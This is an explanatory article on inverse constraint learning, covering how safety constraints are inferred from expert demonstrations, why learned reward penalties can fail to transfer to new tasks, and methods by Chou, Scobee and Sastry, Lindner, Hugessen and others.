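# Inverse constraint learning for recovering unstated safety requirements from demonstrations

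## What does it mean to learn a rule from what people avoid?

Inverse constraint learning (ICL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what is forbidden from how competent people or programs carry out a task. The learner is given the task but not the list of things a sensible person would never do while carrying it out. It infers that list from what the demonstrators avoid, especially when avoiding it takes extra time or effort. Some researchers call the same problem inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) motivate the approach in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* by noting that it can be impractical for a user to program into a robot every constraint it should obey across all its tasks.

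### The lion on the short bridge

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a cartoon. An agent gets more reward the sooner it reaches a goal, and there are two bridges on the way. The lower bridge is quicker, but a lion sits on it. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. The learner practises in a simulator that has both bridges but no lion, so if it trains to maximise its reward, it will learn to use the lower bridge. The first time it runs in the real world, the lion catches it.

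The learner then sees a recording of the expert, who took a longer route that earns less reward in the simulator. If the learner assumes that the expert was trying to score well and knew how to, then something outside the simulator must have ruled out the lower bridge. In the paper's words, the learner could conclude that "(for some unknown reason) the lower bridge must be avoided", which gives it a rule without explaining the rule's purpose.

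A *state* describes the situation at one moment, which in the cartoon is where the agent stands, and an *action* is a move the agent can make. A *policy* gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Following a policy from the start produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. A *demonstration* is a trajectory recorded from someone who does the task while respecting the unstated requirements, like the expert's walk over the upper bridge. The *nominal reward* is the stated objective alone, which here is to reach the goal quickly. The *nominal model* is the learner's model of the environment and task before anyone adds a constraint, which here is the simulator without a lion.

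A nominal model can omit constraints because it is generic or because the environment has changed since it was learned. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a generic driving model that covers many kinds of car, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road may never exceed 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, or 4 m/s², because of its engine. In an experiment with people walking around an obstacle, Scobee and Sastry first learned a nominal reward from walks through the empty space, then used later walks to detect the new obstacle.

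### Hard and soft limits

The usual mathematical form for a nominal model is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost function $c$, which puts a number on how objectionable each step is, and a budget $\varepsilon$ for the total. The agent's problem becomes

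$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$, $r$ is the nominal reward, and $T$ is the last time step. When the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, later steps count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible on average while keeping the average cost at or below $\varepsilon$.

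When $\varepsilon = 0$, every trajectory the policy can produce must have zero cost, because costs are never negative and their average must be zero. This is a *hard constraint*, which no trajectory may break. When $\varepsilon$ is above zero, the constraint is *soft*. It limits the average cost, but single trajectories may exceed that limit. Suppose that crossing the lion's bridge has a cost of 1, that nothing else has a cost, and that there is no discounting. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the agent may cross the bridge in one run out of twenty. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a soft limit even permits steps whose cost is far above $\varepsilon$, provided the agent seldom reaches them. Such a limit might suit wear on a machine, but it does not suit a danger like the lion. Anwar and colleagues consider only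 hard constraints, on the grounds that safety constraints are often of this kind.

A hard constraint also leaves less to learn. Once the budget is zero, a step with a cost of 1 is forbidden just as a step with a cost of 1,000 is, so the learner only has to find the *constraint set*, which is the set of states, actions or state-action pairs that are off limits. Scobee and Sastry allow for sets that rule out a state altogether (never be on the lower bridge) or an action in every state (never accelerate above 4 m/s²). A set can also rule out every step that has some *feature*, meaning a property that the learner can compute from the state and action. To impose a constraint set on the nominal model, one removes the forbidden actions from those available in each state.

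A constraint set doesn't record why each entry is there. In the driving example, the legal limit and the engine's limit would both appear as state-action pairs that never occur, so a learner would not distinguish them. This may be harmless for the same car on the same road, but it becomes a problem when someone fits a stronger engine, which changes only the engine's limit.

### Two problems that run backwards

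Ordinary reinforcement learning works out a policy from a reward, while inverse problems start from behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is older and better known than ICL, and the two differ in what they assume is known.

| | Starts from | Looks for | Answer for the two bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL | Demonstrations and a model of the environment | A reward function that makes the behaviour optimal or nearly so | The lower bridge carries a penalty |
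| ICL | Demonstrations, a nominal model and the nominal reward | A constraint set that explains the behaviour | The lower bridge is forbidden |

Chou and colleagues draw the same contrast between their method, which finds the constraints when the objective is known, and IRL, which finds the objective when the constraints are known.

There are two reasons to give the learner the reward. Anwar and colleagues argue that most objectives have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and that the task part is often easy to write down. Liu and colleagues add that if the reward and constraints are both unknown, many combinations of the two explain the same demonstrations. IRL is already ambiguous without unknown constraints, since a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Fixing the reward reduces this ambiguity, though many different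 constraint sets can still fit the same data.

Knowing the reward also gives ICL its main kind of evidence, because the learner can search for a *counterfactual trajectory*, one the demonstrator could have taken for more reward but did not. The walk over the lower bridge is an example. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the constraints that ICL seeks as ones that forbid highly rewarding behaviour the expert passed up. But if the expert chose the upper bridge for its view, and the nominal reward has no term for views, the learner will mistake that preference for a prohibition on the lower bridge.

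Working backwards from behaviour is an old idea in control theory. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) took an optimal policy and its constraints as given and solved for the objective, whereas ICL takes the objective as given and solves for the constraints. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked which performance measures make a given control law optimal, and Ng and Russell (2000) extended the question to Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Interest in learning constraints has grown since 2018, according to Peng and Billard (2024) in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*. Chou and colleagues published work on it that year, Scobee and Sastry added a probabilistic treatment in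 2019, and Anwar and colleagues used neural networks to learn constraints in continuous environments with unknown dynamics. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) still pair a known reward with an unknown constraint.

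### How careful is the demonstrator?

Learning a rule from what people avoid depends on the expert being good at the task. But people are rarely perfect, and a learner that assumed they were would infer a rule from every small deviation. The learner therefore needs to estimate how unlikely a detour would be if no rule required it.

The usual answer is the *maximum-entropy model*, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for IRL. Many probability distributions over trajectories agree with the average features of the observed behaviour (miles of motorway, number of left turns). Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference among trajectories beyond what the match requires. Under it, trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and a trajectory's probability grows exponentially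 with its reward. Scobee and Sastry write it for constraint learning as

$$P(\xi)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\beta R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}(\xi),$$

where $\xi$ is a trajectory and $R(\xi)$ is its total reward. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\xi)$ is 1 if the trajectory is feasible in the model and 0 if it is not, and $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter $\beta$ describes how closely the demonstrator sticks to maximising reward. At $\beta = 0$ the reward has no influence and behaviour is random. As $\beta$ grows without limit the demonstrator becomes a perfect optimiser.

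Some made-up numbers show how much depends on $\beta$. Say each step costs one point of reward, the lower bridge takes six steps, the upper bridge takes ten, and these are the only two routes. In the simulator without a lion, the model gives the upper bridge these probabilities:

| $\beta$ | Probability of taking the upper bridge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 27% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.03% |

If the walker is careless, the detour is unremarkable, but if the walker is careful, it is so improbable under the nominal model that we have reason to doubt the model. Scobee and Sastry drop $\beta$ from their later equations and let the scale of the reward take its place. This is legitimate because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten. However, the reward scale, which looks like a choice of units, then also encodes an assumption about the demonstrator's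 competence.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, recorded over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. On trips held back for testing, the route the fitted model rated most likely shared 79% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72% for a prediction based only on travel time. The model's route matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 53% of trips. Almost half the trips therefore departed noticeably from the model's best guess, even though its reward was fitted to these same drivers. Some departures were presumably noise, and others must have had causes missing from the road data. To infer prohibitions, a learner has to separate the two, which it cannot do with the formula alone.

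The formula is also exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes, a restriction that Anwar and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the same exponential form.

### Hazard, reason and feature

The cartoon leaves out only the lion, which makes it easy to confuse several things that can be missing separately. The *hazard* is whatever does the harm. The *reason* is why the rule exists, which here is that lions eat travellers. The *feature* is what marks where the rule applies, which for the two bridges is the agent's position.

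A learner's model can include the reason for a rule but omit a particular hazard. Qadri and colleagues mention an off-road vehicle that must keep off terrain that would flip it over. A simulator with decent physics and a penalty for rolling over would contain the reason for that rule, but its map might omit a particular ditch. In the lion example, the simulator contains neither the reason nor the hazard. A requirement has an *invisible purpose* when the reason for it appears in neither the learner's model nor its data. The learner may then find the rule anyway, miss it, or find it with the wrong scope.

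In the lion example, the learner can find the rule because the simulator records where the agent stands. The learner can express the rule as "stay off the lower bridge" without any concept of a lion.

A learner can miss a rule that people consistently follow if its states leave out a feature the rule depends on. Liu and colleagues describe drivers merging onto a highway, where the safe distance between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. Suppose a learner's states include speed and traffic but not weather. Its data then mix short gaps on dry days with long gaps on wet ones. Because a hard constraint may not contradict any demonstration, the learner cannot forbid a gap that some driver safely used in the dry. It therefore cannot learn the stricter rule for rain, even though the drivers obeyed that rule every time it rained.

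A learner that lacks the relevant feature may also mistake another feature for it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) reports an experiment in which people showed a robot how to move while keeping away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for the person's body, but it did have one for a laptop, and "keep away from the laptop" could account for some of the demonstrations. When all the demonstrations were pooled, no hypothesis fitted well, but the laptop hypothesis fitted slightly better than the others. A robot that acted on it would avoid a laptop on an empty desk, but nothing would keep it away from a person sitting somewhere else.

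## Why can learning only a reward lose a safety requirement?

A learner that watches the expert walk over the upper bridge can explain the detour in three ways. The expert may like the upper bridge, perhaps for its view. The expert may dislike the lower bridge, but would cross it for a large enough gain. Or the expert may be following a rule against crossing the lower bridge, whatever the gain. IRL can express the liking or the dislike as a number added to the reward, while ICL expresses the rule. All three explanations predict the same walk, so recordings of this one task can't distinguish them, but their predictions differ when the task changes.

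### One detour, three explanations

In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest route to a goal passes through a state $s^c$ and earns 10, while the second-shortest route avoids $s^c$ and earns 9. The learner knows these rewards and sees that the expert always takes the route worth 9. It can explain this with a constraint that rules out $s^c$, or with a penalty of $1+\eta$ on $s^c$, where $\eta$ is any positive number. With $\eta = 0.5$, the penalty of 1.5 lowers the shortest route's reward to 8.5, so the agent prefers the safe route at 9, as the expert did.

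Now suppose the task changes but $s^c$ does not. The shortcut still earns 10, but the safe route earns only $9-2\eta$, which is 8. With the learned penalty, the shortcut is worth 8.5, so an agent using that penalty takes it and passes through $s^c$, the state that the expert always avoided. An agent with the constraint still takes the safe route.

A bonus of 1.5 for the expert's route would explain the original demonstrations equally well. With only two routes, a bonus on one leads to the same choices as a penalty on the other, and it takes a third route to separate them. Suppose a new path opens that avoids $s^c$ and earns 9.4:

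| Task | Expert likes the detour (+1.5) | Expert dislikes the shortcut (−1.5) | Expert may not take the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut 10, detour 9 | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| Shortcut 10, detour 8 | Shortcut | Shortcut | Detour |
| Shortcut 10, detour 9, new path 9.4 | Detour | New path | New path |

The constraint can be the wrong explanation too. If $s^c$ is only a muddy patch to which the expert assigns a penalty of 1.5, an agent with a constraint will refuse the shortcut even when it is worth 100, which the expert would think silly. Liu and colleagues describe constraints and penalties as different inductive biases, meaning the assumptions a learner uses when the data don't settle the question. With a hazard like the lion, a needless detour is usually the less harmful mistake. That is a good reason to prefer the constraint, but it comes from knowing the stakes rather than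 from the demonstrations.

### How large must the penalty be?

Let $\Delta$ be the extra reward that the shortcut offers in the demonstrated task, and let $p$ be the penalty on it. An expert who optimises perfectly will always take the detour if $p > \Delta$, so the demonstrations give a lower bound on $p$ but no upper bound. If the shortcut offers $\Delta'$ in a new task, the agent avoids it only if $p > \Delta'$. In the example above, $\Delta$ is 1, $\Delta'$ is 2 and the learner picked $p = 1.5$, so the agent takes the shortcut in the new task. Demonstrations from a task where the shortcut offers more extra reward would raise the lower bound. To get an upper bound, the learner would have to see the expert take the shortcut at least once, which would also disprove the hard rule.

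The maximum-entropy model can't determine the penalty $p$ if every demonstration takes the detour. With $\beta = 1$, it gives the detour a probability of $1/(1+e^{\Delta-p})$, which approaches 1 as $p$ grows, so a larger penalty always fits slightly better and there is no best value. The learner still ends up with a finite penalty, but its size depends on when training stops, on any cap on the outputs, or on a regularisation term (an extra term in the training objective that discourages large values), rather than on how dangerous the lion is.

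A learned penalty can fail even when the only change is a larger reward for reaching the goal. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example on a two-by-five grid, with a goal worth 10, a forbidden cell on the direct route, and a discount factor of 0.7. Where the routes split, going straight is worth 4.9 before any penalty and stepping aside is worth about 2.4, so a penalty of 3 makes the agent step aside. The paper then raises the goal's reward to 20 and makes some moves unreliable. Going straight is now worth 6.8 even after the penalty, against about 4.0 for stepping aside, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. The larger reward would have been enough without the unreliable moves, because it doubles the gap between the routes from 2.5 to 5, which is more than the penalty of 3.

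A large enough penalty sometimes has the same effect as a hard constraint. If the reward per step is between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, the total discounted reward from any point onwards is at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If an agent that keeps to the rule also always has a permitted action, then a penalty above $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ on every forbidden action makes breaking the rule worse than keeping it, in every task within those reward limits. With a maximum reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, any penalty above 100 is enough.

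If an action leads into a forbidden state only one time in a thousand, and the agent incurs the penalty on entry, the penalty has to be about a thousand times larger to deter the agent than if the action always led there. The equivalence also holds only if the agent optimises perfectly. With a penalty of 1.5, an agent that follows the maximum-entropy model with $\beta = 1$ would still take the shortcut in Liu and colleagues' original task 38% of the time.

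A learned reward may contain many small penalties, some for lions and some for mud. Multiplying them all by a thousand to enforce the safety requirements would also turn every mild dislike into a prohibition. Someone has to choose which penalties to enlarge, which means deciding which of them are constraints.

### The price of a soft limit

With a soft constraint, the link between penalties and constraints runs through a *Lagrange multiplier*, written $\lambda$, which acts as a price per unit of cost. Instead of imposing the budget $\varepsilon$ directly, one solves

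$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\, c(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]+\lambda\varepsilon .$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of $\lambda c$. The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so it doesn't affect what the agent does. Yue and colleagues cite the standard result that the best value here equals the best value of the constrained problem, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget (*Slater's condition*).

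The right penalty depends on the task as well as on the rule. Suppose the shortcut has a reward of 10 and the detour has a reward of 9. Under the earlier limit of one crossing in twenty ($\varepsilon = 0.05$), the best permitted behaviour uses the shortcut in 5% of runs and gets an average reward of 9.05. The corresponding penalty is 1 per crossing, which equals the shortcut's extra reward. If the detour's reward drops to 8, the penalty rises to 2 even though the limit hasn't changed.

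Even the right penalty doesn't determine the right behaviour. At a penalty of 1, both routes are worth 9, so crossing every time earns the agent as much as crossing one time in twenty. If the penalty is slightly lower, the agent always crosses, and if it is slightly higher, the agent never does.

One could try to learn a reward by IRL and then convert it back into a constraint. Liu and colleagues point out that this conversion requires the optimal multiplier, and that finding it is equivalent to solving the original constrained problem. They doubt this approach would be simpler than learning the constraint directly, but they consider it worth pursuing.

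### When no reward will do

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem of ties cannot always be avoided. Its Proposition 1 states that in some constrained Markov decision processes, every reward function that IRL could return has optimal policies that break the constraints.

The proof needs only one state and two actions. Each action has its own kind of cost, with a limit that lets the agent choose that action at most half the time. For example, the actions could be drawing water from two wells, neither of which may supply more than half of a village's water. The only policy that respects both limits is to pick a well by tossing a fair coin. For the coin toss to be optimal, a reward function must value the wells equally, since otherwise the agent would do better by always using the more valuable one. But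 then always using the first well is also optimal, and this breaks that well's limit. The reward fails because every ordinary Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy, while some constrained ones have only randomised solutions.

The safe coin toss is still one of the optimal policies, so this result is slightly weaker than it may sound. A maximum-entropy agent would choose the coin toss here, because it gives equal probability to options with equal reward. An agent that only maximises the learned reward and breaks ties arbitrarily could still choose an unsafe policy.

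Lindner and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that when several tasks share the same constraints, there may be no single penalty that makes the best permitted policy optimal in every task when added to each reward. This holds even if the learner knows all the rewards. In the village, suppose that a visit to either well is worth 1 in the first task, but in the second task the first well is worth 0 and the second is still worth 1. The coin toss is the only permitted policy in both tasks. It is optimal in the first task only if the penalties on the two wells are equal, and in the second only if the penalty on the second well is larger by exactly 1, so no single penalty works for both.

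Both proofs depend on soft constraints, here the limit of one half. A limit of zero removes an action altogether. If permitted actions remain, the result is an ordinary Markov decision process, which has an optimal policy without randomness. One penalty can then also work for many tasks, as long as it is large enough for the task where breaking the rule gains the most reward. A learner can still lose a hard rule by choosing too small a penalty, as in the example with routes worth 10 and 9.

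Lindner and colleagues also compared their constraint-learning method with three ways of using IRL in experiments. The first inferred a reward for each demonstration and averaged them. The second learned a separate reward for each demonstration and a shared penalty. The third started with the true rewards and learned only the shared penalty. In ten-by-ten grids with 20 goals and limits on how often the agent could visit 10 of the cells, none of the three IRL methods learned safe policies. They came closest on the same kind of task they had learned from, but they often broke the constraints even there. This was true even of the method that had the true rewards, so not knowing the rewards can't fully explain the failures.

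Results in a driving simulator were similar. The learner saw cars turning left and right at a crossroads and then had to drive straight on. The IRL policies usually avoided crashes, which also lowered their reward, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances, since obeying these made reward harder to earn. Violations became considerably more frequent when the learned penalty was combined with a new reward. Lindner and colleagues think this is probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. The driving results come from only five random seeds per setting, compared with 100 for the grids.

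### The case for learning a penalty anyway

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ICL methods often take on needless complexity. Write $J(\pi,f)$ for the average total of a function $f$ along the trajectories of policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy. ICL is commonly set up as three nested problems:

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c).$$

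The innermost problem trains an agent to do as well as it can under the current penalty. The middle problem adjusts the weight of that penalty, and the outermost searches for a cost function under which the expert does better than the agent. All three affect each other, which makes training unstable.

Hugessen and colleagues prove that the middle problem is redundant if the set of candidate cost functions is a *convex cone*. The property they use is that any candidate multiplied by a non-negative number is also a candidate. In that case $\lambda c$ is just another cost function, and the learner can search for it directly:

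$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,\,r-c)-J(\pi,\,r-c).$$

This is IRL, except that the learner keeps the known reward $r$ and learns only a correction to it. Earlier ICL methods used networks whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. These networks don't meet the condition, because doubling an output can take it outside that range.

Hugessen and colleagues tested two versions of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on five simulated robots: an ant, a half-cheetah, a walker, a swimmer and an inverted pendulum. Most of the constraints put part of the track off limits. IRL-Base caps the learned cost at 20. IRL-Plus removes the cap and instead keeps costs low for states and actions in the expert's data, while letting other costs grow. It also estimates future reward and future cost separately, and periodically resets part of its networks. Each version trained for 5 million steps with five random seeds.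 The researchers measured the reward collected before the first violation and the share of episodes with any violation, and summarised each measure with four statistics.

The main comparison was with an existing implementation of the method from the 2021 paper *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. IRL-Base had significantly fewer violations than that implementation on three of the four statistics, and its rewards were generally higher, though the difference was not always significant. IRL-Plus had significantly higher rewards on all four statistics and significantly fewer violations on three. Most of the improvement from IRL-Base to IRL-Plus came from the new way of keeping costs low.

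Previous work suggested that IRL performs poorly with flawed demonstrations, so the experiments also included training on half-cheetah data in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories broke the constraint. IRL-Plus and the older ICL method both kept violations near zero. IRL-Plus collected more reward at all three levels, but the difference was significant only at 20%. An earlier IRL baseline collected no reward before its first violation.

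These results are good evidence that the simpler method can work, but weaker evidence that it is better than the older one. The two methods used different reinforcement-learning algorithms, and Hugessen and colleagues had considerable difficulty getting the older method to work with theirs. Results also varied a lot between seeds. They say they cannot conclude that IRL is strictly better in all cases.

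A follow-up, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, applies the method to small robot cars that should stay in the right-hand lane. The known reward is for speed, and the learner infers the lane rule from an expert controller. On a large simulated loop, adding the learned correction to the speed reward nearly doubled the time spent in the lane. Cars trained by full IRL, with no known reward, mostly stayed in the lane but hardly moved, as did cars with a reward designed by hand. The car with the learned correction drove well but spent more time out of its lane than those two did, as expected when a finite penalty competes with a reward for speed. The model trained on a small simulated loop also made a few successful turns around a real one.

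### Does the penalty survive a new task?

Hugessen and colleagues trained and tested their robots on the same task, where any penalty above the minimum needed to deter unsafe behaviour is enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accepts that a learner can pick up safety implicitly through a reward that penalises unsafe behaviour, but argues that safety must be treated explicitly for rewards to transfer efficiently to new tasks. Yue and colleagues examined this directly in response to Hugessen and colleagues.

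The trade-off is that learning a constraint may take more samples than learning a penalty. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed is larger for a constraint by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 11 for $\gamma = 0.7$ and 10,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The extra samples are used to estimate which of the actions the expert passed up would have earned more reward. Since these are upper bounds, the difference in practice may be smaller.

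A learned hard constraint transfers to a new environment more safely than a learned penalty. If a state-action pair is forbidden in both the old and the new environment, a correctly learned constraint keeps the agent away from it. A learned penalty may not, because new rewards or dynamics can outweigh it.

Yue and colleagues tested this in four grids of seven by seven cells. During learning the goal was worth 1 and 5% of moves were random. In the new environments the goals were worth 2, 7, 7 and 15, and 10% of moves were random. The penalty learner settled on a good policy faster in the original grids but broke the constraints in the new ones, while the constraint learner's costs fell to zero. In another test they used a soft limit and changed only the goal's reward:

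| Goal reward in the new task | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned penalty | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Learned constraint | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Another test used the half-cheetah from the earlier benchmark, with its rewards raised by 10% and some noise added to its observations. The penalty learner had stopped entering the blocked region during training, but it entered the region again after these changes. The constraint learner did better. The test used three seeds, and because the rewards and observations changed together, it doesn't show which change caused the penalty learner to fail.

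Learned soft constraints can also fail, for much the same reason as penalties. In another of Yue and colleagues' examples (leaving out the discounting), a forbidden shortcut has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8. The expert's detour again shows only that the shortcut's cost is above the budget, so a learned cost of 0.85 explains it. Then the dynamics change, so that an agent heading for the costly cell enters it only 90% of the time. The true average cost is now 0.9, still over budget, but the learned cost averages 0.765, so the agent takes the shortcut.

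### Setting a new price for each task

Hugessen and colleagues propose a solution to the transfer problem. The function they learn is a constraint's cost function multiplied by an unknown number. They suggest using it as a constraint in the new task and working out a new multiplier there, so that nothing is lost. They ran no transfer experiment to check this, and Yue and colleagues' tests don't check it either, because they keep the penalty at its old size.

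Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, build this kind of adjustment into their method. After each round of training, the price changes according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J(\pi,c)-\delta)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\delta$ is the permitted cost. Take the new task with routes worth 10 and 8, a cost of 1 for the shortcut, a permitted cost of zero and a step size of 0.5. At first the price is zero and the agent takes the shortcut. Each round with a violation adds 0.5 to the price, and once it passes 2 the agent switches to the safe route. The learner has carried over the cost function and the limit, and has found the new price by trial and error.

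Kim and colleagues note that Proposition 2 doesn't apply to their method, because they scale the learned constraint separately for each task. In the village, the constraint could assign a cost of 1 to the second well and zero to the first. Multiplying that cost by zero in the first task and by 1 in the second makes the two wells tie in both tasks, which no fixed penalty could do. Proposition 1 still matters because the ties remain. A single cost function also can't represent both of the village's limits, since an agent that always uses the first well incurs no cost under this one.

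Adjusting the penalty weight requires a safe training environment, because the agent breaks the rule repeatedly while the weight is still too low. It also requires a cost function that is very close to zero for everything harmless. If the learner has wrongly given the safe route a small cost and the cost limit is zero, the weight will keep rising and the agent will start avoiding the safe route too.

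*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits an overall learned reward into a part for the task and a constraint that applies across tasks, by making the policies that follow from the two parts as different as possible. The learner needs to know what kinds of task reward are possible, but doesn't need to know the task's actual reward in advance.

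Another approach is to collect more varied demonstrations. Earlier work showed that learned rewards can transfer if the expert demonstrates the task under sufficiently different dynamics. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of demonstrations needed by choosing the most informative dynamics, and they prove guarantees that hold for any new dynamics. This approach is strong if the expert is weighing up rewards, because then there is a true penalty to find. If the expert is following a hard rule, no true penalty exists, and each demonstration with a greater temptation to break the rule only raises the minimum penalty that would explain the expert's behavior.

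## How does an avoided shortcut become evidence of a prohibition?

A recording of an expert's detour doesn't show the shortcut the expert avoided, so the learner has to reconstruct that shortcut from the nominal model and then infer what could have ruled it out. Chou and colleagues use logical deduction, narrowing down where the unsafe region lies with each declined shortcut. Scobee and Sastry use statistical inference to find the prohibition that makes the expert's choices most probable.

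### Cheaper routes as clues

Chou and colleagues work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Their learner is given the cost that the expert is minimising, how the system moves, the limits on its controls, and where each task starts and ends. It uses these to search for other trajectories that have a lower cost than the demonstration and obey every rule it was given. If the demonstration is optimal, each of these trajectories must break a rule that the learner wasn't given.

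To find such trajectories, the learner uses *hit-and-run sampling*. It treats the whole demonstration as one point in the space of possible trajectories, picks a random direction, and moves a random distance that way, stopping only at feasible trajectories that score better than the demonstration on the task objective. Then it repeats the step from the new point. In the long run, this samples evenly from all such trajectories.

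The learner next divides the space into cells $z_1,\dots,z_G$ and gives each cell a value $O(z_i)$, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The values have to satisfy two kinds of condition:

$$\sum_{z_i\,\in\,\text{demonstration}} O(z_i)=0,\qquad\qquad \sum_{z_i\,\in\,\text{cheaper trajectory}} O(z_i)\ge 1 .$$

Every cell on a demonstration is safe, and every trajectory that scores better on the task objective passes through at least one unsafe cell. Finding cell values that meet these conditions is an *integer program*, a search over whole numbers for which standard solvers exist.

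The problem usually has many solutions, so the learner also checks which cells are unsafe in all of them. To test a cell, it adds the constraint that the cell is safe and runs the solver again. If no solution remains, the cell must be unsafe.

An avoided shortcut is weak evidence if it crosses many unexplored cells. Ten such cells can be labeled safe or unsafe in 1,024 ways, and the evidence rules out only the labeling in which all ten are safe. If the shortcut crosses only one unexplored cell, that cell must be unsafe. Chou and colleagues therefore also look for shortcuts that change only a short stretch of the demonstration, or even a single point on it.

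They show how much the clues help on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. Before any demonstrations, there are $2^{25}$ possible unsafe sets, or about 34 million. The demonstrations narrow these down as follows:

| Demonstrations | Sets left using only the demonstrations | Sets left using cheaper trajectories too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
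| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ in two cells. At least one of the two must be unsafe, but no task has a shortcut that passes through only one of them. More demonstrations would therefore not show which of the three sets is right.

### Why the learner can only prove the edge

Chou and colleagues show in a theorem that every state the learner can prove unsafe lies within $\Delta x$ of the unsafe region's boundary, where $\Delta x$ is the furthest the system can move in one time step.

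When demonstrators avoid a trajectory with a higher reward than the one they took, the learner can infer only that something along it is unsafe. To identify the unsafe state, the learner must already know that every other state on the trajectory is safe, including the ones just before and just after. It can therefore identify only unsafe states that are one step from a state known to be safe. If people walk around a pond that is ten metres wide and each step covers one metre, the learner can prove at most that the outer metre is off limits. Any route to the middle also crosses the outer metre, which is enough to explain why nobody took it.

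Forbidding a ring around the pond keeps a walker out of the water just as well as forbidding the whole pond. But a robot with a three-metre stride could step over the ring into the water without breaking the learned rule.

The learner often can't prove that even the whole edge of an unsafe region is unsafe. If the demonstrator is minimizing path length, a straight demonstration provides no evidence of unsafe cells, since no route between its ends is shorter. For the same reason, the method could not prove that cells beside the long straight sides of the U were unsafe. Chou and colleagues found that the proven region tended to be much smaller than the true one. They filled in the rest by assuming that neighbouring cells are usually alike, which recovered the U exactly in their simplest system. The assumption suited the compact shapes in these tests, but it is not guaranteed to hold.

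In continuous time, the learner can prove unsafe only the states on the boundary of the unsafe region. It can infer more by sampling trajectories at discrete points, but it may then mark the wrong cell as unsafe, because the trajectory might have crossed the truly unsafe cell between two points. In a test with a simulated car, this error produced a cluster of forbidden cells outside the true obstacle.

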